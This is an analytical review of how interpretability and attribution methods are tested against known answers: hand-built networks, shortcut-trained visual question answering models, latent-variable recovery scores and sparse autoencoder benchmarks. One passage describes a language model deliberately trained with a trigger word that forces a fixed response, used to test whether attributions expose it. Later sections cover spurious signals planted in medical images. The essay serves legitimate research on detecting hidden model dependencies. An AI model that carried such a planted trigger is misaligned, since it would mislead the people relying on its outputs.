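Zhang and colleagues built a network by hand to name the foreground colour that covers the most pixels in an image. Its first layers test whether a pixel's red, green and blue values equal given numbers. To detect the value 127, for example, one group of units outputs 1 for anything above 126 and another outputs 1 for anything above 127, so their difference is 1 only at 127. Later layers count the matching pixels. Each pixel of a given colour adds the same amount to that colour's score, so the correct attribution is known from how the network was built. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters,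 roughly half as many as a small standard image network.

Several popular methods did badly on it, or did well only under the right settings. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the predicted colour from those that counted against it. Integrated gradients, which measures attributions relative to a reference image, passed when the reference had the true background colour, a dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel. It failed when the reference was black, which is only slightly darker, with a value of 0. For a natural photograph, nobody knows which reference is right.

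Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test a common way of judging explanations, which is to add pixels in order of their supposed importance and watch the output. They ranked the attribution methods this way, and the result had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking from the known answer. When they added channels that respond erratically to colours outside the design, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar inputs, the correlation fell to 0.02.

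If a method is meant to work for all image networks, failing on one hand-built network shows that it doesn't, but passing shows only that it works on that network. Akhavan Rahnama makes a similar point about simple transparent models such as logistic regression, where each feature's contribution can be read from its weight and value. These models solve the blame problem, but people developed explanation methods for models that nobody can read, and success on transparent models may not carry over to those.

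Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, extended the approach to a set of small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. In one network, some inputs add the same constant to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and their attribution should be zero. DeepLIFT, a widely used attribution method, had an error of 62.9 on this network in its default implementation in Captum, a popular software library. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Moving the step to where DeepLIFT's inventors recommend reduced the error to zero. On networks trained for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the bug.

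Hand-built networks can also make a method look less accurate than it is on trained networks. In another test, one feature cancels the effect of a second, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had errors of about 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.06 on trained ones, even though the trained networks had learned the task imperfectly. In the hand-built network, the cancellation pushes a hidden unit to zero, where its gradient vanishes and gives gradient-based methods no information. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units.

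Even when every weight is known, the correct attribution also depends on the rule for assigning credit. Lee and colleagues derive their correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. If a model outputs the product of two inputs, setting either one to zero removes the whole output, so each could be given full credit. The Shapley value gives each half. A method that correctly computes scores under one rule will therefore score lower on a test based on the other.

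### Networks trained to follow a known strategy

Neither set of hand-built networks combines modalities, and nobody has much practice writing the weights of a large vision-language model, so training is the practical alternative. Lee and colleagues included a small language model trained to produce a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. A good attribution should point to that word. Deleting words one at a time gave the trigger all of the attribution in a version that responded very reliably, but a share of 0.078 in a less reliable version. The method may have failed on the less reliable version, or that version may have depended less on the trigger. Trained models therefore bring back the problem of deciding whether the method or the model is responsible for a poor result.

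Hasić, Wang and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity in a multimodal test (*Which Modality Decides?*, 2026). They paired images of handwritten digits with text records containing an independently chosen number, and trained separate classifiers to predict the digit, the number or both. The text holds no information about the digit, so a classifier that predicts the digit accurately must be using the image. Their own attribution method correctly identified the dominant modality for every input they evaluated.

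Their design establishes which modality a model uses but reveals little about interactions. Even the classifier that predicts both values does not need to combine them, because the log-probability of "digit 3 and number 7" can be the sum of the log-probabilities of the digit and the number. A task can therefore require both modalities and still be purely additive.

### The grid questions of GridVQA-X

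*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of explanation methods. It uses two networks trained to need both the image and the text but to use them differently, and tests whether explanations reveal the difference.

Each image is a grid of coloured shapes, and each question asks about some of them, for example "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares are the targets and the blue circle is an anchor. Questions have up to three anchors, and some involve no positions, such as how many red squares the grid contains. Some ask for a count and others only whether a target exists. In "mixed" questions, both colour and shape identify the objects. Each type of question comes with both sparse and dense grids.

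A network could take a shortcut by ignoring the anchor and counting all the red squares. Whether this gives the right count depends on where the program places the other objects. In the first dataset, called the adversarial set here, the program adds decoys, which are objects that look like targets but are in the wrong place. For each anchor, it finds the region that violates that anchor's condition but satisfies all the others, and puts at least one decoy there if the region exists. In the second dataset, the shortcut set, every object that looks like a target lies inside the correct region.

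Suppose the question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green triangle?" and two squares satisfy both conditions. The adversarial grid also has two other red squares. One is left of the circle but below the triangle, and the other is above the triangle but right of the circle.

| Rule | Answer, adversarial grid | Answer, shortcut grid |
|---|---|---|
| Apply both conditions | 2 | 2 |
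| Ignore the triangle | 3 | 2 |
| Ignore the circle | 3 | 2 |
| Count every red square | 4 | 2 |

Counting everything that looks like a target gives the correct answer to every question in the shortcut set and to 36% of questions in the adversarial set. Ignoring one of two anchors gives the correct answer to only 16% to 17% of the mixed counting questions on dense adversarial grids.

Belsare and colleagues trained one network on each dataset. Both networks use the architecture of MDETR, a transformer that detects the objects a text refers to. They trained each network first to draw boxes around those objects and then to answer the question. The network trained on the adversarial set (the sound model) answered almost every question in that set correctly.

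### What the accuracy check establishes

The network trained on the shortcut set (the shortcut model) was 100% accurate on its own data, 49% accurate on the adversarial set, and 8% accurate on two-anchor mixed questions.

The 49% is an average over very different results. The shortcut model was still 100% accurate on questions about colour and shape alone, and between 80% and 100% accurate on questions that compare two counts. Both results are consistent with the idea that it ignores positions. On spatial counting questions, its accuracy averaged about 20% for sparse grids and 3% for dense ones. The 8% is its accuracy at counting on sparse grids, compared with 2% on dense grids.

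The shortcut model's average accuracy on spatial questions about existence is about 53%. A decoy always makes the shortcut give a wrong answer on counting questions but not on existence questions, although Belsare and colleagues argue that it does on both. If a red square exists in the right place, a network that ignores positions will correctly answer "yes" however many decoys there are. It is wrong only when the answer is "no", so with about as many "yes" as "no" answers, it should be right about half of the time, as the shortcut model was.

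The counting results are more informative because the shortcut model did worse than guessing. It was right for 14% of the three-anchor mixed counting questions on sparse grids, while always answering "1" would have been right for 37%. Some systematic error must be lowering its accuracy, and overcounting is the obvious candidate. A sharper check would compare its wrong answers with the total number of matching objects. If the model answers 4 whenever there are four red squares, it is very probably counting red squares.

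Even that would be evidence about the network's behaviour, which does not reveal its internal workings. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two networks, only one of which has feedback loops, whose outputs follow exactly the same law. No test of their outputs can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Ordinary training produces milder versions of this problem. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 16 of 20 pairs of networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations differed and they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

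How much this matters depends on the explanation method. Some of the methods in the comparison, including InterSHAP and EMAP, use only a model's outputs, so they would give identical scores to two networks whose outputs match on every possible input, even if the networks work differently inside. The problem for these methods is that accuracy on two datasets covers only a small part of the possible inputs. The methods also run the network on inputs with hidden patches, missing words or mismatched questions, and high accuracy on complete questions is weak evidence of how the network behaves on those inputs.

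The sound model's accuracy is strong evidence that it applies the position rules on grids like those in its training data, though whether it "reasons spatially" in general is a separate question. This evidence is most of what an experimenter needs to test an explanation of the model's answer on such a grid.

### Heat maps for the two models

Three of the methods produce heat maps over the image. Belsare and colleagues scored these maps mainly by relevance mass, the share of a map's total weight that falls on the objects they define as correct (the targets and anchors). A gradient-based version of MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the sound one. Belsare and colleagues conclude that MultiViz does not detect the difference between the models and that MultiSHAP favours the shortcut model.

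These numbers alone cannot support that conclusion. A perfect explanation would highlight only the targets for the shortcut model on the shortcut set, and both the targets and the anchors for the sound model on the adversarial set. If the mask covers targets and anchors, as the definition implies, both explanations get the full score of 1, so a perfect method would produce equal scores. Telling the strategies apart requires separate scores for the anchors, which only the sound model uses, and for the decoys, which only the shortcut model counts.

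Another problem with the comparison for MultiSHAP is that each model was explained on its own dataset, so the scores can differ even if the method behaves the same way on both. For example, a method that always spreads its weight evenly over the anchors and everything that looks like a target would have a relevance mass of 4/6, or 0.67, on the adversarial grid in the table, which has two targets, two anchors and two decoys. On the shortcut grid, which has no decoys, its relevance mass would be 1.

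Questions without spatial conditions are a rough control because both models can answer them in the same way. When these questions asked for the number of objects of a given colour and shape, MultiSHAP's relevance mass was again higher for the shortcut model, at 0.752 against 0.667 on sparse grids and 0.852 against 0.692 on dense ones. For existence questions without spatial conditions, it was lower for the shortcut model on sparse grids. Gaps of this size can evidently arise without any difference in strategy.

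Belsare and colleagues also explained the shortcut model's answers on adversarial grids, so both models can be compared on the same images. This is the more reliable comparison, but the figures 0.689 and 0.616 do not come from it.

A more serious finding is that MultiSHAP highlighted the decoys as well as the targets for the sound model, although the model's accuracy shows that it can tell them apart. Belsare and colleagues take this as proof that MultiSHAP cannot represent a spatial condition, but the way MultiSHAP calculates its scores suggests a more specific explanation.

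*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes an interaction score for each pair of an image patch and a word. The score has the same four terms as the Shapley interaction index for two modalities, averaged over random selections of the other patches and words. The algorithm keeps each of the other patches and words with a probability of one half, and replaces hidden patches with zeros and hidden words with a placeholder.

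For the question about red squares left of the blue circle, one pair consists of a decoy and the word "red". To reject the decoy, the model needs the words "left", "blue" and "circle" and the patch with the circle. All four are visible in only one of sixteen selections. In the others, the model receives an incomplete question, and counting a red square in the wrong place may be reasonable. Some of the weight on the decoys may therefore accurately reflect how the model responds to incomplete questions, but it is a poor guide to which squares the model counted in the complete one. Scores for pairs are also poorly suited to "left of", which links two objects and a word.

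The other two methods struggled even to locate objects. Belsare and colleagues used a threshold to turn the heat maps into regions, then measured how well these overlapped with the correct objects, where 1 is a perfect match. DIME, which tries to separate the contributions of single modalities from their interactions, reached about 0.2 for the sound model. Its weight was spread so widely that its relevance mass rose on dense grids just because targets filled more of the grid. MultiViz stayed below 0.1. This low overlap is better evidence against MultiViz than its equal scores for the two models, since both models need to locate the targets. However, a gradient map can consist of scattered bright pixels, and the threshold may then keep too few of them to fill an object even if they lie inside it.

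### Interaction scores and the number of anchors

EMAP and InterSHAP each summarise a model's cross-modal interaction in a single score. Belsare and colleagues expected the sound model's score to rise with each added anchor and the shortcut model's score to stay constant. On mixed counting questions, the sound model's scores fell instead.

| Measure | One anchor | Three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.921 | 0.629 |
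| EMAP | 0.821 | 0.673 |

EMAP also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, which Belsare and colleagues call a hallucination. They explain it by saying that masking either modality harms the shortcut, but EMAP does no masking. Hessel and Lee define the interaction as whatever the closest additive prediction cannot reproduce. Belsare and colleagues describe EMAP correctly in their appendix, but their main text wrongly says that it looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction.

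By that definition, the shortcut should score high. Suppose a network only counts the objects a question names. Image A has three red squares and one blue circle, and image B has one red square and three blue circles.

| Question | Output for image A | Output for image B |
|---|---|---|
| How many red squares? | 3 | 1 |
| How many blue circles? | 1 | 3 |

The average output is 2 for each question, for each image and overall. EMAP's additive prediction is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 in all four cases, which is wrong every time. The network ignores positions completely, but all the variation in its outputs still comes from interaction, as in XOR, because the question determines which objects count and the image determines how many of them there are. Belsare and colleagues call the shortcut cross-modal in some places and unimodal in others, but only "cross-modal" is accurate. A score of 60% may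 well be correct, but it cannot distinguish a simple interaction from a complicated one.

The same example gives reason to doubt that the score must rise with every anchor. This network has no anchors and its interaction share is already 100%, so additional reasoning steps could not raise it. The share measures how much the output depends on the pairing of image and text, not how many steps are needed to produce it.

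The scores might also fall because the answers become easier to guess. More conditions leave fewer squares to count, so the answers cluster at low numbers. If the EMAP score is the share of accuracy that the model loses, a perfect model whose additive version always guessed "1" would lose 63% on three-anchor questions with sparse grids, close to the reported 67%. The skew in the answers could therefore account for much of the fall, without any error in EMAP.

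Mismatched inputs may contribute too. EMAP and the original form of InterSHAP both combine questions with images from other samples. This can pair a question about the blue circle with an image that has no blue circle, so the question has no correct answer. With three anchors, an image is less likely to contain all the objects the question mentions, so more of the score depends on how the network responds to unanswerable questions, which were absent from its training.

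The program behind the grids could help to settle this because it already contains the exact rule for each strategy. An experimenter could use these rules in place of the trained networks, as Wenderoth and colleagues did with XOR, after deciding what each rule should answer when an anchor is missing. The experimenter could then calculate the interaction score that EMAP or InterSHAP should report for each number of anchors. A falling score would count as an error only if the exact rule did not produce the same fall.

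## Recovering hidden variables that the simulator has set

Some interpretability methods are meant to find hidden (latent) variables, such as the severity of a disease. In a simulation, the experimenter sets each variable's value for every sample and can compare it with the value the method finds. The method returns unnamed units in no particular order, so the experimenter must first work out which unit corresponds to which variable.

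### Scoring the match

Suppose a simulator has three independent hidden variables and a method returns three units. The table shows the absolute correlation between each variable and each unit.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Scanner setting | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The usual score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each variable with a different unit to maximize the total correlation, then averages the correlations of the pairs. Unit 1 is the best match for severity, but pairing them would leave age with a unit it barely correlates with. The highest total comes from pairing severity with unit 2, age with unit 1 and the scanner setting with unit 3, so the MCC is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67. A looser score matches each variable with its best unit, even if another variable has the same one. This gives (0.7 +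 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70 and counts unit 1 twice.

MCC penalises a method that mixes variables. Suppose a and b are independent variables with equal variance, and the method returns two units, a + b and a − b. Adding and subtracting the units recovers a and b, up to scale. But each unit has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each variable, so the MCC is 0.71. Another common score, R², is the share of the variables' variance that a regression on all the units explains, and here it is 1. A high R² with a much lower MCC therefore suggests that the method kept the information but did not separate the variables.

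For features that are either present or absent, researchers also use precision and recall. Suppose a feature is present in 100 samples and its matched unit is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 90/120 = 75% and recall is 90/100 = 90%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here.

### Shared and private variables

*Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, LatentVerse, for examining embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent their inputs. LatentVerse splits the embeddings of two modalities into a shared part and a private part for each modality, then measures how well each part predicts a label.

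The simulator used by Alafrange and colleagues has six hidden variables. Two affect both modalities, two affect only modality 1 and two affect only modality 2. Each pair has a label with four possible values. Alafrange and colleagues report that information about the shared label was concentrated in the shared part, and that each private label was easiest to predict from the matching private part. They do not measure how well the variables themselves were recovered, which is a harder task. A classifier could predict a private label just as well from the sum and difference of its two variables as from the variables themselves, because the label records only whether each variable is above or below its median.

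The simulator's shared and private variables also have different distributions. The shared ones are coin tosses with a little noise, so they form tight clusters, while the private ones vary continuously. Swapping these distributions would show whether the clusters make the shared variables easier to find.

A fourth label combines the other three. Alafrange and colleagues say that neither modality alone can predict it, which is true only if "predict" means predict perfectly. The simulator sorts the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations into at most eight classes. Modality 1 contains the shared label and its own private label, so four combinations remain possible. Someone who knew only these two labels could be right at least 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight equally common classes.

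Alafrange and colleagues use the simulation to justify applying the tool to heart recordings and heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health database. In that data, the patient's sex was clearest in the shared part. This is plausible because sex affects both the recordings and the scans, but nobody knows the true split.

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, try to recover the variables themselves. In their setting, the variables can affect one another, and some modalities share variables while others do not. For example, inflammation might affect a brain scan and a blood test but not a genetic test. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover each variable separately, up to a smooth change of scale.

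On numerical data with two modalities, the method had an R² of 0.96 and an MCC of 0.76. With four modalities, the scores were 0.88 and 0.69. The gaps between R² and MCC resemble the example with a + b and a − b, so the method may have kept most of the information without fully separating the variables. A curved relationship between a variable and its unit could also lower the MCC.

They then used Multimodal3DIdent, which pairs text descriptions with computer-drawn images of a coloured object under a coloured spotlight. Their method had an MCC of 0.81 and an R² of 0.50, while MultiView, an earlier method, had 0.82 and 0.46. Each method's MCC is hard to reconcile with its R². A unit whose correlation with a variable is 0.81 explains 0.81², or 66%, of its variance, so a linear regression on all the units should explain at least as much. The MCC and R² probably cover different variables or use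 different kinds of correlation or regression.

The proof doesn't apply to this dataset either. It shows that individual variables can be separated only when each modality shares no variables with at least one other modality. Multimodal3DIdent has only two modalities, and they share variables, so a good score on it is evidence for the method but not for the theorem.

The last dataset contains gene expression simulated by the program SERGIO. Benhamza and colleagues report the best MCC, 0.98, "confirming its applicability to real datasets". This does not follow, because these data are simulated too, and an MCC can be calculated only where the hidden variables are known. The next-best method scored 0.97, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

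The result shows that the method works on data from this simulator. A biologist would need reason to believe that the method's assumptions hold for real cells before expecting the same result there. The model treats each modality as an exact function of the hidden variables, with no measurement noise. It allows shared variables to affect private ones but not the reverse. The learning procedure also presets a limit on how many variables the modalities share, which is not known for real data. SERGIO may break some of these assumptions. If it does, the high score is evidence that the method can tolerate those particular violations.

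### Sparse autoencoders and SynthSAEBench

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is a weighted sum of the few directions relevant to the text. The model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

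A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate this sum into its parts. Its encoder turns the activation into a few active units, and its decoder multiplies each unit's value by a learned direction and adds the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units, whether or not the learned directions are the ones the model uses.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a generator that has 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together. Most belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is active, and features with the same parent cannot be active together. About 34 features are active at a time. The autoencoders have only 4,096 units, because real ones probably also have fewer units than the language model has concepts.

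Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training encourages the first units to capture the most general concepts, recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Another design, matching pursuit, gave the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations did contain the information needed to identify them.

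Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that several of these results match earlier findings on language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders score well on tests of their units despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit has the opposite pattern.
- Classifiers trained with labels do better than autoencoders at detecting concepts.
- Allowing more active units raises recall and lowers precision.
- Two popular designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, perform almost equally well.

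This agreement is better support than most simulators have. However, the scores for language models are indirect, because nobody knows those models' true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "controlled lower-bound test". They argue that an autoencoder that fails when every concept is built to be a direction is unlikely to succeed on a real language model. This argument works only if the simulator is no harder than a real model in other ways. They acknowledge that they do not know the right number of features or the right amount of correlation. They estimate that directions in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. If the real model has far fewer features, the simulator is harder in this respect, and an autoencoder's failure on the simulator is weaker evidence that it would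 fail on the real model.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler generator with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of units and the correct target for active units. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reconstructed the activations well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

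The contrast was even sharper when all features were equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. A feature counted as found if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The closest of 3,200 random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

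Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They could not measure recovery on these activations, so they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one component was random and frozen. If the usual scores reflect learned features, the fully trained autoencoders should score much higher. The table gives their results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single unit, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing units alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

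| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model described each unit and then used the description to predict when the unit would be active. These predictions scored 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version kept close to random directions.

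Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match full training is somewhat too strong. No single baseline matches it on every score. Across both models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, with only three runs of each version.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still move a long way towards a real feature, reaching a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with one at right angles to the start. The version with fully fixed directions is a cleaner test, and its probing score of 0.69 is still uncomfortably close to 0.72.

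TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to these scores, since its frozen versions also remained competitive on Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK recovered synthetic features well only because the generator was simple. They may be right, but they also argue that scores on real activations do not measure recovery, so similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to recover real features.

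Two research groups can reach different rankings even on the same synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka had the best recovery on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on it, and Matryoshka came last, with a score of 0.31 against 0.64 for TopK when 20 units were active. The groups used different training settings and different recovery scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK.

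Repeating the training is another check that needs no known features. If two runs that differ only in their random starting values find different directions, they cannot both have found the complete set of true ones. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes short training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between directions from different runs was within 1.5% of the level expected by chance.

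### Checking the scores against known features

Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the scores they apply to real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores for language models. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests, and checked whether the tests ranked the autoencoders by how well their directions matched the true ones.

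Probing ranked the autoencoders fairly well. Its rank correlation with true quality was 0.82 when it used 16 units to detect combinations of features. However, it hardly separated the better autoencoders. Almost all of these had a probing accuracy above 0.99 for single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted probe perturbation removes the units most important for one concept and measures whether the damage is limited to that concept. At its standard setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting units can remove a bias from a classifier, such as a link between profession and gender. Its correlation with true quality was 0.65 when it removed 10 units, the standard setting, but −0.64 when it removed 500.

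Chanin also scored a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features. On spurious correlation removal, it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, which is a clear fault in the metric that no test on a language model could have exposed in this way. The size of the correlation is less certain, because at the standard setting it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the generator in reasonable ways.

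Chanin could not check the tests that rely on written descriptions or on editing facts, because synthetic features have no meaning in words. These are the two tests on which the best random baseline came closest to full training.

### Features shared by images and text

None of these autoencoder studies tests recovery across modalities. SynthSAEBench and the 3,200-feature generator each produce a single stream of activations, so they cannot show whether an autoencoder represents a dog in a photograph and the word "dog" as the same concept.

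In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on pairs of embeddings generated from known features, some shared by both modalities and some private to one. They compared a standard autoencoder with an "aligned" one, whose training also rewards similar unit activity for an image and its matching text.

In the version of the data where each shared feature has the same direction in both modalities, the standard autoencoder matched the true pattern of feature use with an accuracy of only 0.29, and the aligned one reached 0.52. Dhimoïla and colleagues call the aligned autoencoder's result a success, although it is far from full recovery. In the other version, where the directions differ between modalities, both autoencoders reached about 0.82. Reconstruction was almost perfect in every case, with an R² of at least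 0.99, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the failures.

They then applied the aligned autoencoder to six vision-language models, including CLIP, which places images and captions in a common space. They concluded that the shared units carry the entire signal linking images with text. The synthetic test supports this use of the aligned autoencoder only if real shared concepts have the same direction in both modalities.

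Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found evidence that vision-language models represent the same concept in different directions for images and text. They trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings from four models. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the unit in each autoencoder that best detected the object, then compared the two units' directions. The average cosine distance was 0.511, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Training noise could explain some of this difference, since two autoencoders rarely learn identical directions. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because directions for matching image and text features were further apart than those from separate autoencoders trained on the same modality.

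When the image and text versions of a concept have different directions and active features are rare enough, an autoencoder with enough units provably reconstructs best by giving each version its own unit. A researcher who finds one unit for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog" therefore cannot conclude that the model treats them as unrelated.

A simulator can match real data on the statistics its designer checks and still have the wrong structure. For example, Dhimoïla and colleagues designed both versions of their generator to imitate the similarities between real CLIP embeddings, but each shared feature has one direction in one version and two in the other.

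All these autoencoder tests also assume that each feature is a single direction within a modality, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge may not hold for every concept. A model might represent compass bearings as points on a circle, with north next to north-east. An autoencoder could cover the circle with a dozen units, each active for a narrow range of bearings, and a researcher might mistake them for a dozen separate concepts. The generators contain no circles, so an autoencoder could recover every feature in them and still split up a circle this way in a real model.

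## Natural data with features set by the experimenter

Researchers make semi-synthetic data by inserting a known feature into natural data such as photographs or X-rays. The rest of the data keeps the complexity that fully synthetic data lacks, and researchers can remove the feature without leaving a hole by restoring the original.

### Objects pasted into photographs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every combination was equally common, so the object gave no clue to the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene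 network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

An attribution method should therefore give the object much more weight in the object network than in the scene network. Among the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, showed the clearest difference. Guided backpropagation's maps, which tend to trace edges, hardly differed between the two networks. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a scene barely changed the network's outputs. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much more weight than the pixels it covered.

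Experimenters can control where an inserted feature is more easily than how much a network relies on it. Yang and Kim trained one network on pictures with a dog in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. The dog alone was enough to identify these forests, but the network's accuracy on them only fell from 97% with the dog to 78% without it, so it had also learned to recognise the forest. For a network trained with dogs in every scene, accuracy fell from 95% to 93%. The dog mattered more to the first network, but nobody knows exactly how much it contributed. Yang and Kim therefore compare attributions between networks instead of assigning each feature a correct score.

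### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested the scores researchers use to judge heat maps when the correct answer is unknown. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each of the six shapes was a class, and all classes had the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape predicted the label. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues then compared heat maps from ten methods with the shape's pixels and checked which scores agreed with this comparison.

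Average Drop, a widely used measure of sufficiency, agreed least. It keeps only the highlighted parts of the image, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect result. The researchers' own score, ARCC, agreed best. It combines a measure of the map's stability, a reward for small maps, and an existing score called ROAD, which tests whether removing highly ranked pixels does more damage than removing low-ranked ones. The reward for small maps helps here because the correct answer is always a single shape, often a very small one. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with removable parts, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone.

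The network might use the background even though the background does not predict the class, so Domeniconi and colleagues may be wrong to call any weight on it "definitely an error". For example, a round face in the crowd might raise the network's score for "circle". With 99% accuracy, we know only that such effects rarely change the answer. The network might also distinguish a triangle from a square by one corner, in which case a map of that corner would be more faithful than a map of the whole shape.

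### Measuring the correct answer by intervention

An experimenter can avoid these assumptions by measuring how each part of the input affects the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a part and use the resulting change in the network's output as that part's true importance. They design the training data to include inputs like those the removals produce, so the network is familiar with them. The importance values reflect the network's behavior even when its predictions are inaccurate, as with their time-series classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.63.

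Their data are all synthetic, but the same approach works for an object pasted into a photograph, provided the network has also trained on photographs without the object. They used silhouettes of the FunnyBirds, time series that trace the distance from a bird's centre to its outline, and tables with three numerical features. The scores below measure overlap with the true importance, where 1 is perfect.

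| Data | Highest overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP all estimate importance from the model's outputs on many altered inputs. A second measure tests whether a method ranks relevant pixels above irrelevant ones. On this measure, LIME scored highest for silhouettes, at 0.93, while the plain gradient scored 0.5, the chance level.

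The gradient scored 0.98 on tabular data largely because of the choice of intervention. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one of 100 steps and record the change in output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. LIME was set up to replace features with zero, which is usually a much larger change. An intervention shows how the network responds to a change, but the experimenter still has to choose which change to measure.

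### Signals planted in medical data

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious feature to someone who does not suspect it. Its hypothetical example is an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. The researchers added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs.

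To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the signal's class, they counted the network as relying on it. For a normal network, the share that switched had to be below 10% for every signal.

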